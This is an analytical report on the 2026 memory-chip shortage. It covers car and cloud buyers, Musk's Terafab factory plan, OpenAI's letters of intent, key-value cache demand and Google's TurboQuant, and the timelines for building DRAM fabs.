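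Cars also use flash memory to log faults and record what the sensors detected before a crash. Every write wears a flash cell slightly, so a chip that stores constant logs has to be very durable. Tesla recalled about 135,000 cars in the United States in 2021 because the flash memory in their touchscreen systems was wearing out.

A carmaker typically chooses its chips two or three years before a model goes on sale, then builds that model for five years or more. Many cars in production in 2026 therefore use DDR4 or its low-power version, LPDDR4, which the big memory makers are abandoning. Older memory is also no longer cheap. DDR4 cost $28 per gigabyte under contract in November, compared with $24 for the newer DDR5 in September.

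Switching to DDR5 is slow because a processor works only with certain types of memory, so a new type can mean a new processor, circuit board and software tests. Even the same type of chip from a different maker needs testing. Under AEC-Q100, a standard from the industry's Automotive Electronics Council, the chipmaker runs some samples hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and repeatedly cycles others between extreme cold and heat. The parts supplier then retests the finished computer, and the carmaker may retest the whole vehicle. If the chip affects braking or steering, engineers also have to show that a memory error can't cause a dangerous failure. All this can take a year or more, so a carmaker that loses its memory supplier may have no approved replacement for several quarters.

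### Why carmakers bargain weakly

The world buys about 90 million new cars a year. If each contained 16 gigabytes of DRAM, they would use about 1.4 billion gigabytes. Judging by the memory makers' revenue and average price, that is only about 3% of the annual rate at which they were selling memory in the third quarter of 2026. The memory makers could easily sell that 3% to server customers instead.

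Yicai Global's *Rising Memory, Chip Prices Eat Into China's Auto Industry Profits* (2026) quotes Wu Yongqiao, who runs the driver-assistance business in China for the German parts maker Bosch. Wu said that Samsung, Micron and CXMT, three major suppliers of car-grade DRAM, charge the same prices worldwide, which "means no one can negotiate." According to TrendForce data in the same article, cloud and AI companies had secured most of the supply for 2027, and other customers could get only 60–70% of what they had requested. Some customers probably inflated their requests, so the real gap may be smaller.

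Carmakers do have an advantage over phone makers, because memory is a small part of what a car costs. The average electric or plug-in hybrid car in China sold for about $23,100 in October 2026. Sixteen gigabytes of DDR5 rose from 0.3% of that price in October 2025 to 1.7% in September 2026, when it cost $384 under contract. A carmaker can't finish a $23,100 car without those chips, so it makes sense to pay several times the going rate for them if necessary, which the maker of a $100 phone can't do.

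### Panic buying and higher costs

In February, Counterpoint analyst MS Hwang told Mochizuki that there were already "signs of panic buying within the auto sector." Hwang gave no figures, but such buying would have been reasonable, because three months of extra memory costs a carmaker little compared with a stopped production line. Many carmakers had lost production to chip shortages during the pandemic.

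TechNews' *搶不到記憶體 美汽車、消費電子產業籲政府解決* (2026) relays a Reuters report that by June the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main lobby group for American carmakers, had written to the US government asking for help, along with groups representing retailers, electronics companies and medical equipment makers. The groups warned of sharp price increases and damage to American supply chains. Lobby groups have an incentive to stress the danger, so the letter is better evidence of worry than of actual losses.

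That summer, General Motors warned of large cost increases, and the Chinese carmaker BYD raised the price of its driver assistance by 20%, according to Morales (2026) in *AI memory shortage is now increasing the price of cars*. BYD's increase falls on the buyers whose cars need the most memory. Huang (2026) found in *AI demand-driven memory crunch leaves smart cars exposed* that Chinese carmakers faced sharper shortages because cars with advanced software were spreading quickly in China. Carmakers elsewhere were also absorbing some of the cost and changing how they bought chips, according to Huang (2026) in *AI memory squeeze pushes automakers to shield supply chains*.

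In November, Wu said higher DRAM prices had added about €2 billion to Bosch's costs worldwide. Bosch also makes household appliances and power tools, so not all of that comes from cars. The company estimated how much more a car's electronics would cost in 2027, counting only price increases for DRAM, circuit boards and a common type of capacitor.

| Type of car | Bosch's estimate of the added cost | In dollars |
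|---|---|---|
| Gasoline or diesel, basic driver assistance | 2,000–3,000 yuan | $300–450 |
| Electric, some advanced driver assistance | 4,000–8,000 yuan | $600–1,200 |
| Advanced driver assistance and a high-end Qualcomm chip for the displays | 10,000–20,000 yuan | $1,500–3,000 |
| Highest specification for both | 20,000–25,000 yuan | $3,000–3,750 |

Bosch sells these parts to carmakers and wants them to accept higher prices, so its estimates could be high. The first row is plausible for a car with about 16 gigabytes of DRAM, which had already become about $315 more expensive by September. A basic car may well have less, but car-grade chips cost more than ordinary ones. The banks HSBC and UBS estimated that a medium-sized electric car with advanced software would cost 6,000–14,000 yuan more to make. Their figure includes lithium and other metals as well as chips, which makes it roughly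 consistent with Bosch's.

These amounts are small compared with the price of a car but can exceed the profit on it. Chinese carmakers kept only 1.5% of their revenue as profit in the first half of 2026. At that rate, they would earn about 2,300 yuan on a car that sells for 154,000 yuan, the average price for electric cars and plug-in hybrids in October. Bosch's estimate for an electric car with some advanced driver assistance is roughly two to three and a half times that profit. An executive at a large carmaker told Yicai that an extra 5,000 yuan per car would cost a company selling 300,000 cars a year 1.5 billion yuan.

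### Whether the shortage cost carmakers production

Chinese car sales fell steeply in 2026, but the memory shortage is probably not the main reason. Retail sales of passenger vehicles were 22.3% lower in the first ten months than a year earlier, and 27.1% lower in October. The average price of an electric or plug-in hybrid car also fell, from 184,000 yuan in 2023 to 154,000 in October 2026, whereas phone prices rose. If carmakers had been unable to get enough chips, cars would have become scarce and discounts should have shrunk.

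Tesla, by contrast, had more orders than it could fill. In July, its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that the supply of batteries and electronic components would limit production growth, according to AllMind (2026). He didn't mention memory chips specifically. 苏 (2026) reported in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* that Tesla built 464,391 cars in the third quarter, 4% more than a year earlier, and delivered 486,532. Its order backlog was the largest in four years, and its stock of unsold cars fell from 15 days' worth to 11.

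Tesla might have built more cars with more chips, but its figures don't show how many more, and it kept naming batteries as a constraint. On the July call, Musk thanked Micron for "a very significant allocation on reasonable terms" of memory that would cover several years. He gave no volumes or prices, but a multi-year agreement with an existing maker will probably do more for Tesla's memory supply before 2028 than its own factory can.

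### Musk's case for a factory

Musk argued for the factory on Tesla's earnings call of 28 January 2026. He expected a lack of chips to limit Tesla's growth in three or four years. Mochizuki quoted him as saying in late January, "We've got two choices: hit the chip wall or make a fab." According to MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026), he had concluded that even the most Samsung, Micron and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could produce wouldn't be enough. Tesla would therefore need a "Terafab," a very large American factory that would make both processors and memory and also do the packaging, which means joining finished chips together and connecting them to the rest of a device. He thought memory might be an even tighter limit than processors.

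Musk's "chip wall" was a forecast for about 2029 or 2030. He made it during the shortage, so news reports linked the two, but the biggest constraint Taneja named on the same call was battery packs. Musk was mostly thinking about self-driving cars and Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. Tesla hopes to eventually build millions of these robots a year, each with its own AI computer.

He also worried that a war or blockade in East Asia could cut off most of the world's DRAM. Tesla had agreements for processors from TSMC's plant in Arizona and Samsung's in Texas, but he said the United States had no advanced memory factories operating at scale. (Micron does make DRAM in Virginia, mostly older types for customers such as carmakers.) If the supply from East Asia were cut off, even an inefficient American factory would be valuable.

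In July he made a third argument, about speed. A smaller development factory in Austin would make the masks that carry a chip's pattern, make the chips, and package and test them, all in one building. Tesla's engineers could try a new design quickly instead of waiting for several companies to do their parts. This is a good reason to build a research factory, but not to mass-produce DRAM, where success depends mainly on making the same design as cheaply as possible.

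Musk answered doubts about Tesla's inexperience by pointing out that it had once been new to making cars and battery cells too. Tesla announced its own large battery cell in 2020, and by mid-2026 its Texas factory could make more than 40 gigawatt-hours of the cells a year, according to EVwire (2026). But batteries were still limiting car production. Tesla seems able to learn a difficult manufacturing business, though slowly enough that it still depends on outside suppliers years later.

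### The plan grows

Musk launched Terafab in Austin on 21 March as a joint project of Tesla and SpaceX. SpaceX, his rocket company, had bought his AI company xAI the month before. EVXL's *Tesla and SpaceX Launch Terafab Chip Factory in Austin With No Timeline* (2026) put the estimated cost at $20–25 billion. Bloomberg's *Musk Says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI Chip Project to Kick Off in Texas* (2026) noted that Musk had no background in chip production and a history of overpromising. Intel joined in April, but the companies haven't explained how the partnership will work.

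The project now has two parts. Tesla is building the research factory at its Austin site, and SpaceX is responsible for the first phase of the main plant in Grimes County, northwest of Houston, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon's Terafab Is Moving at "Light Speed"* (2026). The costs in the table cover different parts of the project, so they can't be added together.

| 2026 | Stated cost | What it covers |
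|---|---|---|
| March | $20–25 billion | The project as launched |
| May | About $3 billion | Tesla's research factory, a few thousand wafers a month |
| May | $55 billion, rising to as much as $119 billion | The main plant, without and with later phases |
| August | $16.8 billion | A factory planned by a company called Terafab AI, LLC |
| October | More than $15 billion | Initial investment in Grimes County |

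The $55 billion figure comes from a public notice that Bloomberg's *SpaceX Flags at Least $55 Billion Investment in Chip Plant* (2026) described. Hong (2026) reported in *Everything's bigger in Texas* that the $16.8 billion factory would be five times the size of the world's largest building. The October figure is from 每经网's *马斯克称Terafab工厂有望生产全球领先芯片* (2026), which also lists 3,000 jobs, a site of about 3,000 acres and a $30 million grant from Texas.

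In November, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* reported that Terafab had informally told equipment makers of an even larger target, processing a million wafers a month after 2032, with about 700,000 of them for memory. If all the memory were DRAM, those 700,000 wafers would rival Samsung's entire DRAM capacity and equal about 31% of world DRAM output, based on CSIS's estimate of the total.

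Even $119 billion is probably too little for that target. If a memory factory that costs $15–20 billion can process 100,000 wafers a month, seven of them would cost $105–140 billion, and Terafab would still need equipment for the other 300,000 wafers, which are for processors. TSMC's 2025 plan for six processor factories and several other facilities in Arizona came to $165 billion.

Tesla couldn't pay for the factory alone. It earned $787 million in the third quarter of 2026 and had $45 billion in cash and short-term investments, much of which it needed for robots, robotaxis and solar panels. SpaceX was seeking to raise about $75 billion by selling shares to the public, but it had other expensive plans, including AI data centers in orbit.

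SpaceX was more cautious with its investors than Musk was in his speeches. It wrote in its prospectus that "neither Tesla nor Intel are obligated to remain a part of the project," as quoted by Tom's Hardware. The company expected to keep buying much of its computing hardware from other suppliers and gave no assurance that Terafab would meet its goals. Prospectuses routinely warn that plans may fail, so the lack of binding commitments from Tesla and Intel is more telling than the general warning.

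### What a newcomer to DRAM needs

As of October, Musk hoped the Austin research factory would produce a working test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production would start in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. *SpaceX and Tesla’s Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says* (Cherney, 2026) reports that he put "big error bars" on those dates and called them "insanely fast" for the industry. Advanced processor factories in the United States can take three years or more to build.

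The test chip will contain SRAM, a type of memory that stores each bit in a loop of transistors. Chipmakers often start with SRAM because it shows whether their transistors work. But much of the difficulty of making DRAM lies in building billions of tall, extremely narrow capacitors that hold their charge, and SRAM has none. A successful test in 2027 would therefore be good evidence that Terafab can make processors, but little evidence that it can make DRAM. On Tesla's October call, Musk described the 2028 target as volume production of some kind of useful chip, according to 东方财富网's *马斯克：Terafab自研芯片工厂项目进展迅速* (2026), so that target isn't specific to memory either.

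Existing DRAM makers have spent decades learning how to make hundreds of manufacturing steps work together, and they keep most of that knowledge secret. They also own thousands of patents, so a newcomer has to buy licenses or risk lawsuits. None of Terafab's named partners makes DRAM. Intel helped create the DRAM business but left it in 1985, so it can help far more with processors and packaging than with memory. The memory plan would be much more believable if Micron or another established maker agreed to share its DRAM process.

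CXMT is the best recent example of how long it takes a new company to learn to make DRAM. It was ten years old and had strong support from the Chinese government when it reached 9.5% of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Export controls kept it from buying the most advanced machines, which Terafab can buy. But Terafab's goal is to reach a larger scale than CXMT in about six years.

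Equipment is another obstacle. When an analyst asked whether SpaceX had ordered extreme ultraviolet machines from the Dutch company ASML, their only maker, Musk didn't answer directly but thanked ASML and other suppliers for speeding up deliveries. Terafab's buyers had also visited Japan and asked some toolmakers to deliver within months. Suppliers and analysts doubted both the schedule and the demand for so many chips, according to *Musk's Terafab reportedly targets memory output on par with Samsung's DRAM capacity* (Hsiao, 2026).

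A new factory would then need years to raise its yield. Suppose an established maker can produce DRAM for $2 a gigabyte, and a newcomer pays the same to process each wafer but gets only a third as many working chips from it. The newcomer's DRAM would cost $6 a gigabyte. It could still earn a profit at $8, the price GF Securities forecast for 2028. If the price fell to $4, the most hopeful scenario for buyers, it would lose $2 on every gigabyte while its established rivals still made money. Terafab could keep operating if Tesla and SpaceX bought its chips anyway, but they would be paying more for memory than their competitors.

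### How much memory Tesla needs

Tesla's cars need only a tiny part of the planned output. At its third-quarter pace, the company builds about 1.9 million cars a year. If each had 64 gigabytes of DRAM, Tesla would need about 5,000 wafers a month. This assumes that a wafer yields 1,900 gigabytes, roughly the industry average implied by the figures above. The research factory in Austin, with its few thousand wafers a month, could come close to supplying that if it made only DRAM and achieved normal yields.

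The robots wouldn't use all of the main plant's output either. Musk hopes to make 10 million of a later version of Optimus a year. With 128 gigabytes each, they would take about 56,000 wafers a month, or 8% of the 700,000. Most of the memory would have to go to data centers, on Earth or in orbit, or to other customers. Musk wants Terafab to produce enough chips each year for a terawatt of computing, and the memory target makes sense only if something close to that happens. That is less certain than AI companies continuing to buy at the current rate.

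### Effect on the shortage

Terafab will almost certainly not relieve the current shortage. If it meets Musk's dates, its first useful chips will arrive in late 2028, and they may be processors rather than memory. TrendForce expects DRAM contract prices to be falling by the beginning of 2028. If SK Hynix is right that demand will exceed supply until 2030, Terafab's first chips would arrive before the shortage ended, but its early output would be too small to change world prices.

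Terafab could make the shortage slightly worse before then. Chipmaking machines are also in limited supply, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron could put a machine delivered in 2027 to use much faster than a company that has never made DRAM. The effect depends on how many machines Terafab buys, which neither Tesla nor SpaceX has disclosed.

The companies can still back out cheaply. Under the tax agreement for the Texas site, walking away now would cost $10 million, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. Once the campus is complete, it would cost hundreds of millions. Large equipment orders for the main plant or a license for a DRAM process would show much stronger commitment than another target for 2032.

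## Cloud providers and AI companies as buyers

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will together spend about twice as much on data centers and equipment in 2026 as in 2025. They can outbid phone and PC makers for memory because leaving a data center idle costs them more than paying several times the old price. Higher memory prices have made their data centers much more expensive, but there is little evidence that a lack of memory slowed the growth of AI computing in 2026. It could slow that growth in 2027.

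### The cost of waiting

An AI server loses value even when it is idle. Alphabet assumes that its servers and networking equipment last about six years. Suppose a $3 million rack can't run because it lacks $100,000 worth of memory modules. Over six years, the rack loses about $42,000 in value a month. If the price of the modules triples, the provider pays an extra $200,000, which is less than it would lose by waiting five months. Paying the higher price is worthwhile even for somewhat shorter delays, because the provider is also paying for the building and losing income from customers.

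Reuters reported in December 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had placed open-ended orders with memory makers, offering to buy whatever was available at any price. Cloud providers' demand stayed strong in early 2026 even though prices were rising faster than the previous quarterly record of about 35%, according to TrendForce figures in I-Connect007's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak*.

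A provider that is still planning a data center has less reason to pay any price for memory. It can still choose not to build, so its decision depends on the full cost of the memory, which was no longer small by late 2026.

### Record spending

The four companies' capital spending rose from $217 billion in 2024 to about $360 billion in 2025, and early estimates for 2026 totaled about $650 billion. The companies have since raised their plans. The table uses figures from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), including Fitzgerald's own January estimate for Microsoft.

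| Company | Forecast for 2026 made in January, $ billion | Forecast made in October, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | over 140 | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–740 |

In the third quarter they spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald's figures imply about $250 billion for 2024, slightly different from the CSIS figure, but by either measure spending has roughly tripled in two years.

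The companies are running out of spare cash. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, was $62 billion in the year to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Amazon and Alphabet still plan to spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined spending could reach a trillion dollars. They can borrow, but they would find another large rise in memory prices harder to pay for than the last one.

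### OpenAI's letters of intent

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has no comparable business to pay for its data centers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, returned to Seoul at the start of November 2026 still needing to secure enough memory and raise billions of dollars, according to *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026). He had signed the best-known memory deals of the AI boom there thirteen months earlier.

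Those deals, with Samsung and SK Hynix, were letters of intent. They create no enforceable duty to buy or deliver chips, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM*. The companies' announcements on 1 October 2025 support this, and the companies define the figure of 900,000 wafers a month differently. OpenAI (2025) called it a production target for the two makers. Samsung (2025) called it the level that OpenAI's demand was "projected to reach," and promised only to "contribute toward meeting this need." SK Group (2025), the parent of SK Hynix, described it as demand for HBM specifically and left the actual volumes to later talks.

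Kim Yong-beom, a South Korean presidential adviser, said that month that OpenAI wanted the 900,000 wafers in 2029, according to *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026). But the usual figure of 40% of world output compares that demand with estimated capacity for 2025. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output* started from TechInsights' estimate that the world could process 2.07 million DRAM wafers a month in 2024. Adding the 8.7% growth analysts expected gives 2.25 million for 2025, and 900,000 is 40% of that. If capacity then grew by 8% a year, it would reach about 3.06 million wafers a month in 2029, and OpenAI's share would be 29%.

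Estimates of world output also vary. A Korean report carried by New Kerala put it at about 1.5 million wafers a month, which would make the share 60%. That output estimate looks too low, since Burch's figures for Samsung and SK Hynix alone add up to 1.3 million in February 2026.

Neither maker has announced a firm order from OpenAI. In November 2025, SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said that OpenAI had "requested" 900,000 HBM wafers a month, according to SK Group's *SK Hosts SK AI Summit 2025*. A news report on Euronext in September 2026 still described the memory supply as based on letters of intent, and Samsung wouldn't comment on its customers. Altman's November visit produced no new memory deal either, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. OpenAI may have smaller undisclosed contracts, and it also gets memory inside the accelerators it buys or rents, but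 the common claim that it "consumes" 40% of the world's DRAM is wrong.

Burch suspected that OpenAI was asking for more than it needed, perhaps to stop people from running AI models on their own devices. She estimated that 10 gigawatts of Stargate data centers would take about 3 million wafers, less than 30% of the 10.8 million that 900,000 a month would provide in a year. Her total looks about right, although her own figures, 3 million circuit boards at half a wafer each, give only 1.5 million. Each board has 480 gigabytes of conventional DRAM and two accelerators with a combined 384 gigabytes of HBM. At a trade ratio of three and 1,900 gigabytes of conventional DRAM per wafer, each board needs about 0.86 wafers, for a total of 2.6 million.

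But OpenAI may have been planning for more than 10 gigawatts, or for later accelerators with more memory. A letter that doesn't oblige anyone to buy memory is also a poor way to keep it from other buyers.

The letters could still have raised prices by frightening other buyers. TrendForce sharply raised its forecast for that quarter's DRAM contract prices in the weeks around the announcement. But cloud providers had begun stockpiling in the third quarter, so the letters probably sped up a rush that was already under way.

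### What a long-term agreement buys

Cloud providers signed much firmer deals in 2026. Several American providers have multi-year agreements that limit how far memory makers can raise prices, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). Some of these agreements began to include price ceilings in the second quarter, and by the end of the year the ceilings covered nearly half of the volume bought.

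An agreement can also set a price floor, which protects the memory maker. If a provider agrees to pay between $25 and $50 for a chip, it saves $20 per chip when the market price rises to $70 and pays $10 above the market price when it falls to $15. TrendForce's notes on the 2026 agreements describe ceilings but no floors, and the companies keep the terms confidential, so it is unclear how well the makers have protected themselves against a price crash. Prepayment gives them some protection, because a customer that has paid a large deposit has a reason not to abandon the agreement. SK Hynix takes deposits under its five-year agreements.

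In July, Samsung and SK Hynix secured $950 billion of supply agreements with Nvidia, Broadcom and other American companies, according to *Samsung and SK hynix to supply AI memory chips* (Gulf News). If the agreements run for five years, they are worth $190 billion a year, a little under a quarter of the $837 billion that Gartner (2026) expects the world to spend on memory in 2026. In August, *Samsung locks up to 70% of memory chip supply for long-term agreements* (Farooqui, 2026) reported that Samsung's agreements would run until 2031. By October, Samsung reportedly had five-year contracts for 70% of its general-purpose DRAM and all of its HBM (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung secures its profits for the next 5 years amid AI boom*).

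Memory is only part of what large technology companies have committed to buy. Shilov (2026), in *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*, put Google's commitments at $811 billion and Apple's at $57 billion. Although Apple is one of the world's largest buyers of memory for phones, it has committed far less than the companies building data centers.

These agreements don't increase the supply of memory, so whatever they guarantee to one buyer is unavailable to the rest. Suppose buyers want 110 units and the makers can supply 100. If the makers cut every order by the same percentage, each buyer goes without 9% of its order. If agreements instead guarantee cloud providers all 50 units they want, the other buyers get 50 of the 60 they want and go without 17%.

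If price ceilings hold half of the volume to a 5% increase and the average price rises by 15%, the price of the other half must rise by 25%. In July, TrendForce expected further increases in server DRAM prices to come mainly from customers without agreements and from extra orders that customers with agreements placed outside them. The extra orders turned out to matter most in the third quarter. Large cloud providers were therefore protected from steeper increases on their guaranteed volumes while they bid up the price of the remaining supply.

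The price ceilings in cloud providers' server DRAM agreements don't limit what Nvidia charges them for accelerators, which contain HBM that Nvidia buys itself. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) noted that expensive memory gives Nvidia a better justification for charging more.

### Paying more for the same computing power

TrendForce estimated in August that DRAM and NAND would account for 47% of the major cloud providers' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Much of that is due to higher prices. TrendForce expected server DRAM prices to rise by about 270% in 2026, after a 64% rise in the second half of 2025, which would make them about six times as high as in mid-2025. It expected prices of data center drives to be about 4.5 times as high.

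An ordinary server that cost $10,000 in mid-2025, including $2,000 of DRAM, would cost about $20,100 at the end of 2026 if only the price of DRAM changed. Its owner would report twice as much capital spending for the same computing power. Some of the increase in the four companies' forecasts since January must come from higher DRAM prices.

TrendForce's estimate for 2027 is hard to believe, though. TrendForce also expected total spending to rise by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. The table shows what the four numbers imply together, with total spending in 2025 set at 100.

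| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capital spending | 100 | 198 | 297 |
| Memory | | 93 | 202 |
| Everything else | | 105 | 95 |

Cloud providers would have to spend 9% less on buildings, accelerators, processors and networks in 2027 than in 2026, even though TrendForce expects server processor shipments to grow strongly. Another problem is that Alphabet reported that only about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, with the rest going to data centers. Memory is part of that equipment, so it can't be 68% of the total. Even at 47%, memory would take almost three-quarters of the equipment budget, leaving very little for accelerators.

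One company's accounts are too little evidence to judge TrendForce's estimates, which may include memory that providers order in one year and install in the next. Its 2026 figure is more plausible when compared with memory makers' sales. If the four largest providers spent 47% of $730 billion on memory, they would spend $343 billion, or 41% of Gartner's world total. CSIS expected data centers of all kinds to use about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. TrendForce's 2027 forecast is also out of date, because the firm has since lowered its outlook for memory prices.

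### Whether memory has slowed AI computing

In the second quarter of 2026, a shortage of CPUs delayed new servers more than the memory shortage did. TrendForce found that American cloud providers didn't have enough CPUs to assemble servers as fast as planned, so their stocks of DRAM grew. In October, Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data center capacity. A lack of memory might have caused those delays, but problems with power, buildings and accelerators can also cause them.

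Some servers that used memory modules of 96 or 128 gigabytes now use modules of 32 or 64. TrendForce attributes this partly to cost and partly to companies matching their memory purchases to the available CPUs. With smaller modules, a provider can run more servers on the same amount of DRAM, although each server can handle less data at once.

High prices may have slowed computing growth without any visible shortage. A provider that spends an extra $10 billion on the same amount of memory can't spend that money on accelerators. Nobody knows how much more the providers would have built if memory had stayed cheap, and they might have spent less in total instead.

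A shortage of chips is more likely to hold these buyers back in 2027. In July, TrendForce estimated that the supply of server DRAM modules, measured in bits, would grow by only 15–20% in 2027, far less than shipments of server CPUs. In August, it expected the combined supply of server DRAM and HBM to grow by 27%, helped by new factories in the second half of the year. DRAMeXchange said it was still unclear whether high prices would make cloud providers cut their investment. They could first try to get more use out of each gigabyte.

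### How a conversation fills memory

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it. Reprocessing the whole conversation at every step would be very slow, so the model saves some of its earlier work. In each of its layers, it computes two lists of numbers for every token. The model uses the first list, the key, to calculate how relevant that token is to what it is writing now. The second, the value, contains the information it will use if the token is relevant. The saved lists make up the key-value cache, which gets longer with every token.

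The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers. Each layer stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each for every token, so the model stores 163,840 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is about 328 kilobytes. A conversation of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, needs 33 gigabytes, about as much as the DRAM in four phones with 8 gigabytes each.

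The model takes up 140 gigabytes. On an accelerator with 192 gigabytes of HBM, that leaves 52 gigabytes, enough for one such conversation but not two. Each additional user with a long conversation needs more memory, even though they all share one copy of the model.

AI agents make this worse because they read long documents and work through many steps. At a trade show in January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed a slide that read "Context is the new bottleneck," Burch reported. Companies can free HBM by moving the cache of a paused conversation to server DRAM or a solid-state drive until the user returns, but this adds to the demand for both.

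### TurboQuant

On 24 March 2026, Google publicized a compression method called TurboQuant. Google claimed it could shrink the key-value cache to a sixth of its size and make part of the calculation up to eight times faster on Nvidia's H100 accelerator. Models normally store each number in the cache in 16 bits, so a sixfold reduction leaves fewer than three bits per number.

Rounding numbers that coarsely usually damages a model's answers. A few numbers in each list are much larger than the others, and a scale wide enough for them rounds most of the rest to zero. TurboQuant first applies a random rotation, which spreads the large values across the whole list. The numbers then have similar sizes, so the same coarse scale works for all of them. It then uses one bit per number to correct errors that the rounding would cause when the model compares keys. The method works on existing models without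 retraining.

The improvements were smaller than they sounded. The eightfold speedup applied to one step of the calculation and was measured against 32-bit keys, twice the usual size. A service that already stored its cache in 8 bits would shrink it by a factor of about three, not six. Google's researchers had also tested the method mainly on small open models.

Shares in Micron, SanDisk, Western Digital and Seagate fell anyway. Western Digital's and Seagate's hard drives are too slow to hold the cache of an active conversation, so investors seem to have sold anything connected with AI and storage. The researchers had posted their paper in April 2025, eleven months before the shares fell.

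Memory demand kept growing, partly because the method compresses only the cache. In the Llama example, the model and one long conversation use 173 gigabytes. Shrinking the cache to a sixth of its size lowers the total to about 145 gigabytes, a 16% reduction. Training also needs a lot of memory that the method doesn't reduce.

Compression also makes each accelerator more useful. With the smaller cache, the 52 spare gigabytes hold nine long conversations instead of one. A provider with customers waiting will serve nine people rather than remove the extra memory. It can also lower its prices or offer longer conversations, which attracts more use. If each long conversation needs one-sixth as much cache memory but people have more than six times as many, total demand for cache memory rises.

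Retail prices for memory sticks fell somewhat in the months after the announcement, but weak sales were already pulling spot prices down in March. Contract prices kept rising steeply in the second quarter, and by July cloud providers were stockpiling memory for 2027. Meta has since given a clearer example of efficiency and spending rising together. In October it told investors that it expected to make Muse, its AI system, more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. In the same results, it raised the low end of its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion.

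## New factories at Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix

The three big DRAM makers have started or sped up factory projects since the shortage began, but the new buildings will add little memory before 2028. A new memory factory, or fab, takes about three to five years to build and bring to full output, not counting the wait for land and permits. So most of the extra memory that reaches buyers in 2026 and 2027 will come from buildings that were already standing or well under way in 2025. Much of the lack of factory space is due to the makers' caution after the 2023 slump. Since early 2026, though, construction and equipment have probably limited them more than any wish to keep prices high.

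### From empty land to working chips

The times below are rough, and builders overlap the stages where they can.

| Stage | Typical time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | 1–2 years, sometimes 4 or more | Environmental review, power lines, water supply |
| Shell | 12–18 months | Foundations, frame, roof |
| Cleanroom | 6–12 months | Air filters, pipes for pure water and gases |
| Equipment | 6–9 months for a first line | Suppliers install and adjust the machines |
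| Qualification | 3–6 months | Test wafers, then tests by customers |
| Rising yield and output | 1–2 years | Engineers fix defects and add machines |

The time needed for permits varies the most. Micron announced its New York site in 2022. In September 2025 it was still working with the authorities so that it could start preparing the ground, and it poured the first concrete on 9 July 2026. SK Hynix chose Yongin, south of Seoul, for a group of four fabs in 2019 and started building the first in 2025.

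A fab's shell has to be unusually stiff because slight vibrations can blur patterns only a few nanometers wide. The first Yongin fab will have three stacked production floors, according to *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027* (Han, 2026). The building can go up quickly on a site that already has power, water and permits. SK Hynix began work on M15X, an extension of its Cheongju site, in April 2024 and opened the cleanroom about 18 months later, in October 2025.

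Chipmakers order machines well before the cleanroom is ready. By July 2026, SK Hynix had started ordering equipment for Yongin, where it hopes to complete the first cleanroom by February 2027. The first machines should be able to process about 20,000 wafers a month, according to industry sources cited in *SK Hynix reportedly starts ordering equipment for Yongin fab* (Wang, 2026). At roughly 1,900 gigabytes per wafer, that is 38 million gigabytes a month, which is enough for almost 5 million phones with 8 gigabytes each but less than 1% of the world's DRAM capacity.

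Qualification is slow because a DRAM wafer takes around three months to go through the fab. Engineers who change an early step may wait weeks to find out whether it helped. Low yield then limits output for a while longer. If only 40% of the chips from 20,000 wafers work, the line produces as many working chips as a mature line with a 90% yield would make from about 8,900 wafers.

The "first wafers" date in a company's announcement is a poor guide to when buyers will notice any difference. Micron told investors on 30 September 2026 that new fabs usually contribute significantly only several quarters after their first output, according to Wallstreetcn's *美光电话会* (2026).

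### Quicker ways to make more memory

The fastest option is to put more machines into an existing cleanroom. This takes months rather than years, but it depends on how quickly toolmakers can deliver, and the space eventually runs out. Samsung had kept spending on cleanrooms through the slump of 2023, so it had room for new DRAM lines in P4, a large building at its Pyeongtaek site. SK Hynix had room in M15X.

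A maker can also move existing lines to a denser process. Micron's next DRAM process is expected to fit more than 20% more bits in the same area and enter production in the second half of 2027, according to HardverFokusz's *Új technológiai ütemtervet mutatott be a Micron* (2026). With a 20% gain, converting lines that make 100,000 wafers a month would add as much memory as 20,000 new wafers a month, the same as the first installation at Yongin. But newer processes need more steps, which can reduce the number of wafers a cleanroom finishes. If output fell to 90,000 wafers a month, the gain would drop from 20% to 8%. The lines also lose output while engineers convert them.

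Micron has used a third shortcut, buying a finished building. In January 2026 it signed a letter of intent to pay the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC $1.8 billion for a fab in Tongluo, Taiwan. It now expects meaningful shipments from the fab by mid-2027. But few suitable buildings are for sale, and a buyer still needs DRAM machines to fill them.

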